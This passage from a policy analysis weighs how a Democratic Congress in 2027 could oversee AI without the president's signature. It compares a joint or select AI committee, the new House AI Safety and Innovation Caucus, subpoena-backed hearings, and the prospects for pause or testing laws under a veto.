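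Critics came to see the atomic energy committee as a promoter of the industry it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could also grow too close to its industry. With 18 members, it would be an obvious target for companies and super PACs, which could concentrate their lobbying and money on a few people. The chairs of existing committees may also resist losing authority. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, would have to give up much of her influence over AI just as she gained control of its agenda.

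A Senate select committee would be easier to create and would threaten the other committees less, particularly if it could only investigate. But it would be weaker if it could not send bills to the floor. It might hold excellent hearings and then hand its findings to the same committees that failed to agree in 2026.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Meanwhile, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Moran, the Texas Republican, in launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI while keeping the United States competitive. Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia had announced a caucus for AI small businesses in September, which also aimed to start work on federal rules.

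A caucus is a voluntary group of members. It cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the House floor, but it can help members find cosponsors and learn which compromises the other party would accept. Moran's participation is useful because he already has a safety bill with Lieu. The caucus's success will depend on recruiting Republicans who have not yet supported any AI safety bill, since overriding a veto in the House would take about 35 of them.

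### What a presidential veto leaves possible

From January 2027, Democrats will be able to do a lot without Trump's signature. The table is based on the assumption that Congress creates a joint committee by a resolution of both chambers, which does not go to the president.

| Action | House | Senate | Does Trump have to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas by existing committees | Committee rules apply | Committee rules apply | No |
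| House select committee on AI | Majority | No vote | No |
| Senate select committee on AI | No vote | 60 votes if opponents prolong debate | No |
| Joint committee on AI | Majority | 60 votes if opponents prolong debate | No |
| Law requiring tests or reports | Majority | 60 votes to end debate | Yes, unless two-thirds of each chamber override him |
| Development pause or ban | Majority | 60 votes to end debate | Yes, unless two-thirds of each chamber override him |

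Hearings could produce results quickly. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation in September 2026, but a committee with subpoena power can compel a witness to appear. The committee could also ask for OpenAI's internal safety warnings or the audit reports that companies promised under the White House accord. These steps would not require developers to change their models, but they could show which problems a law needs to solve.

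A pause has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president, because overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and most Republicans oppose slowing development while China continues. Slotkin's committee is therefore a more practical proposal for 2027 than the pause she announced with it. Supporters can still campaign for a pause, and a vote on one would show which members were serious about it.

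A testing law has better prospects. Nuala O'Connor, the technology governance expert, told Newsweek that there seemed to be bipartisan support for safety requirements and perhaps for independent testing and incident reports. Solender points out that crises can revive cooperation between the parties, as the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol did before Congress passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But President Biden wanted to sign all three laws. A crisis in 2027 would have to persuade Trump as well as Congress, or frighten enough Republicans to override his veto.

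In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for internet companies. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Democrats could attach an AI testing rule to a defense bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. But Republicans were defending military pay and weapons programs in 2020, and they might demand that Democrats drop the AI rule before they would vote to override.

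Trump might sign a bill that required every frontier developer to undergo the outside audits in his accord, because Republicans could present it as his policy. Democrats would probably have to leave out the power to block a release. They would also have to decide whether to accept some preemption of state laws in return, and accepting it could lose the support of Cantwell and others who want to protect those laws.
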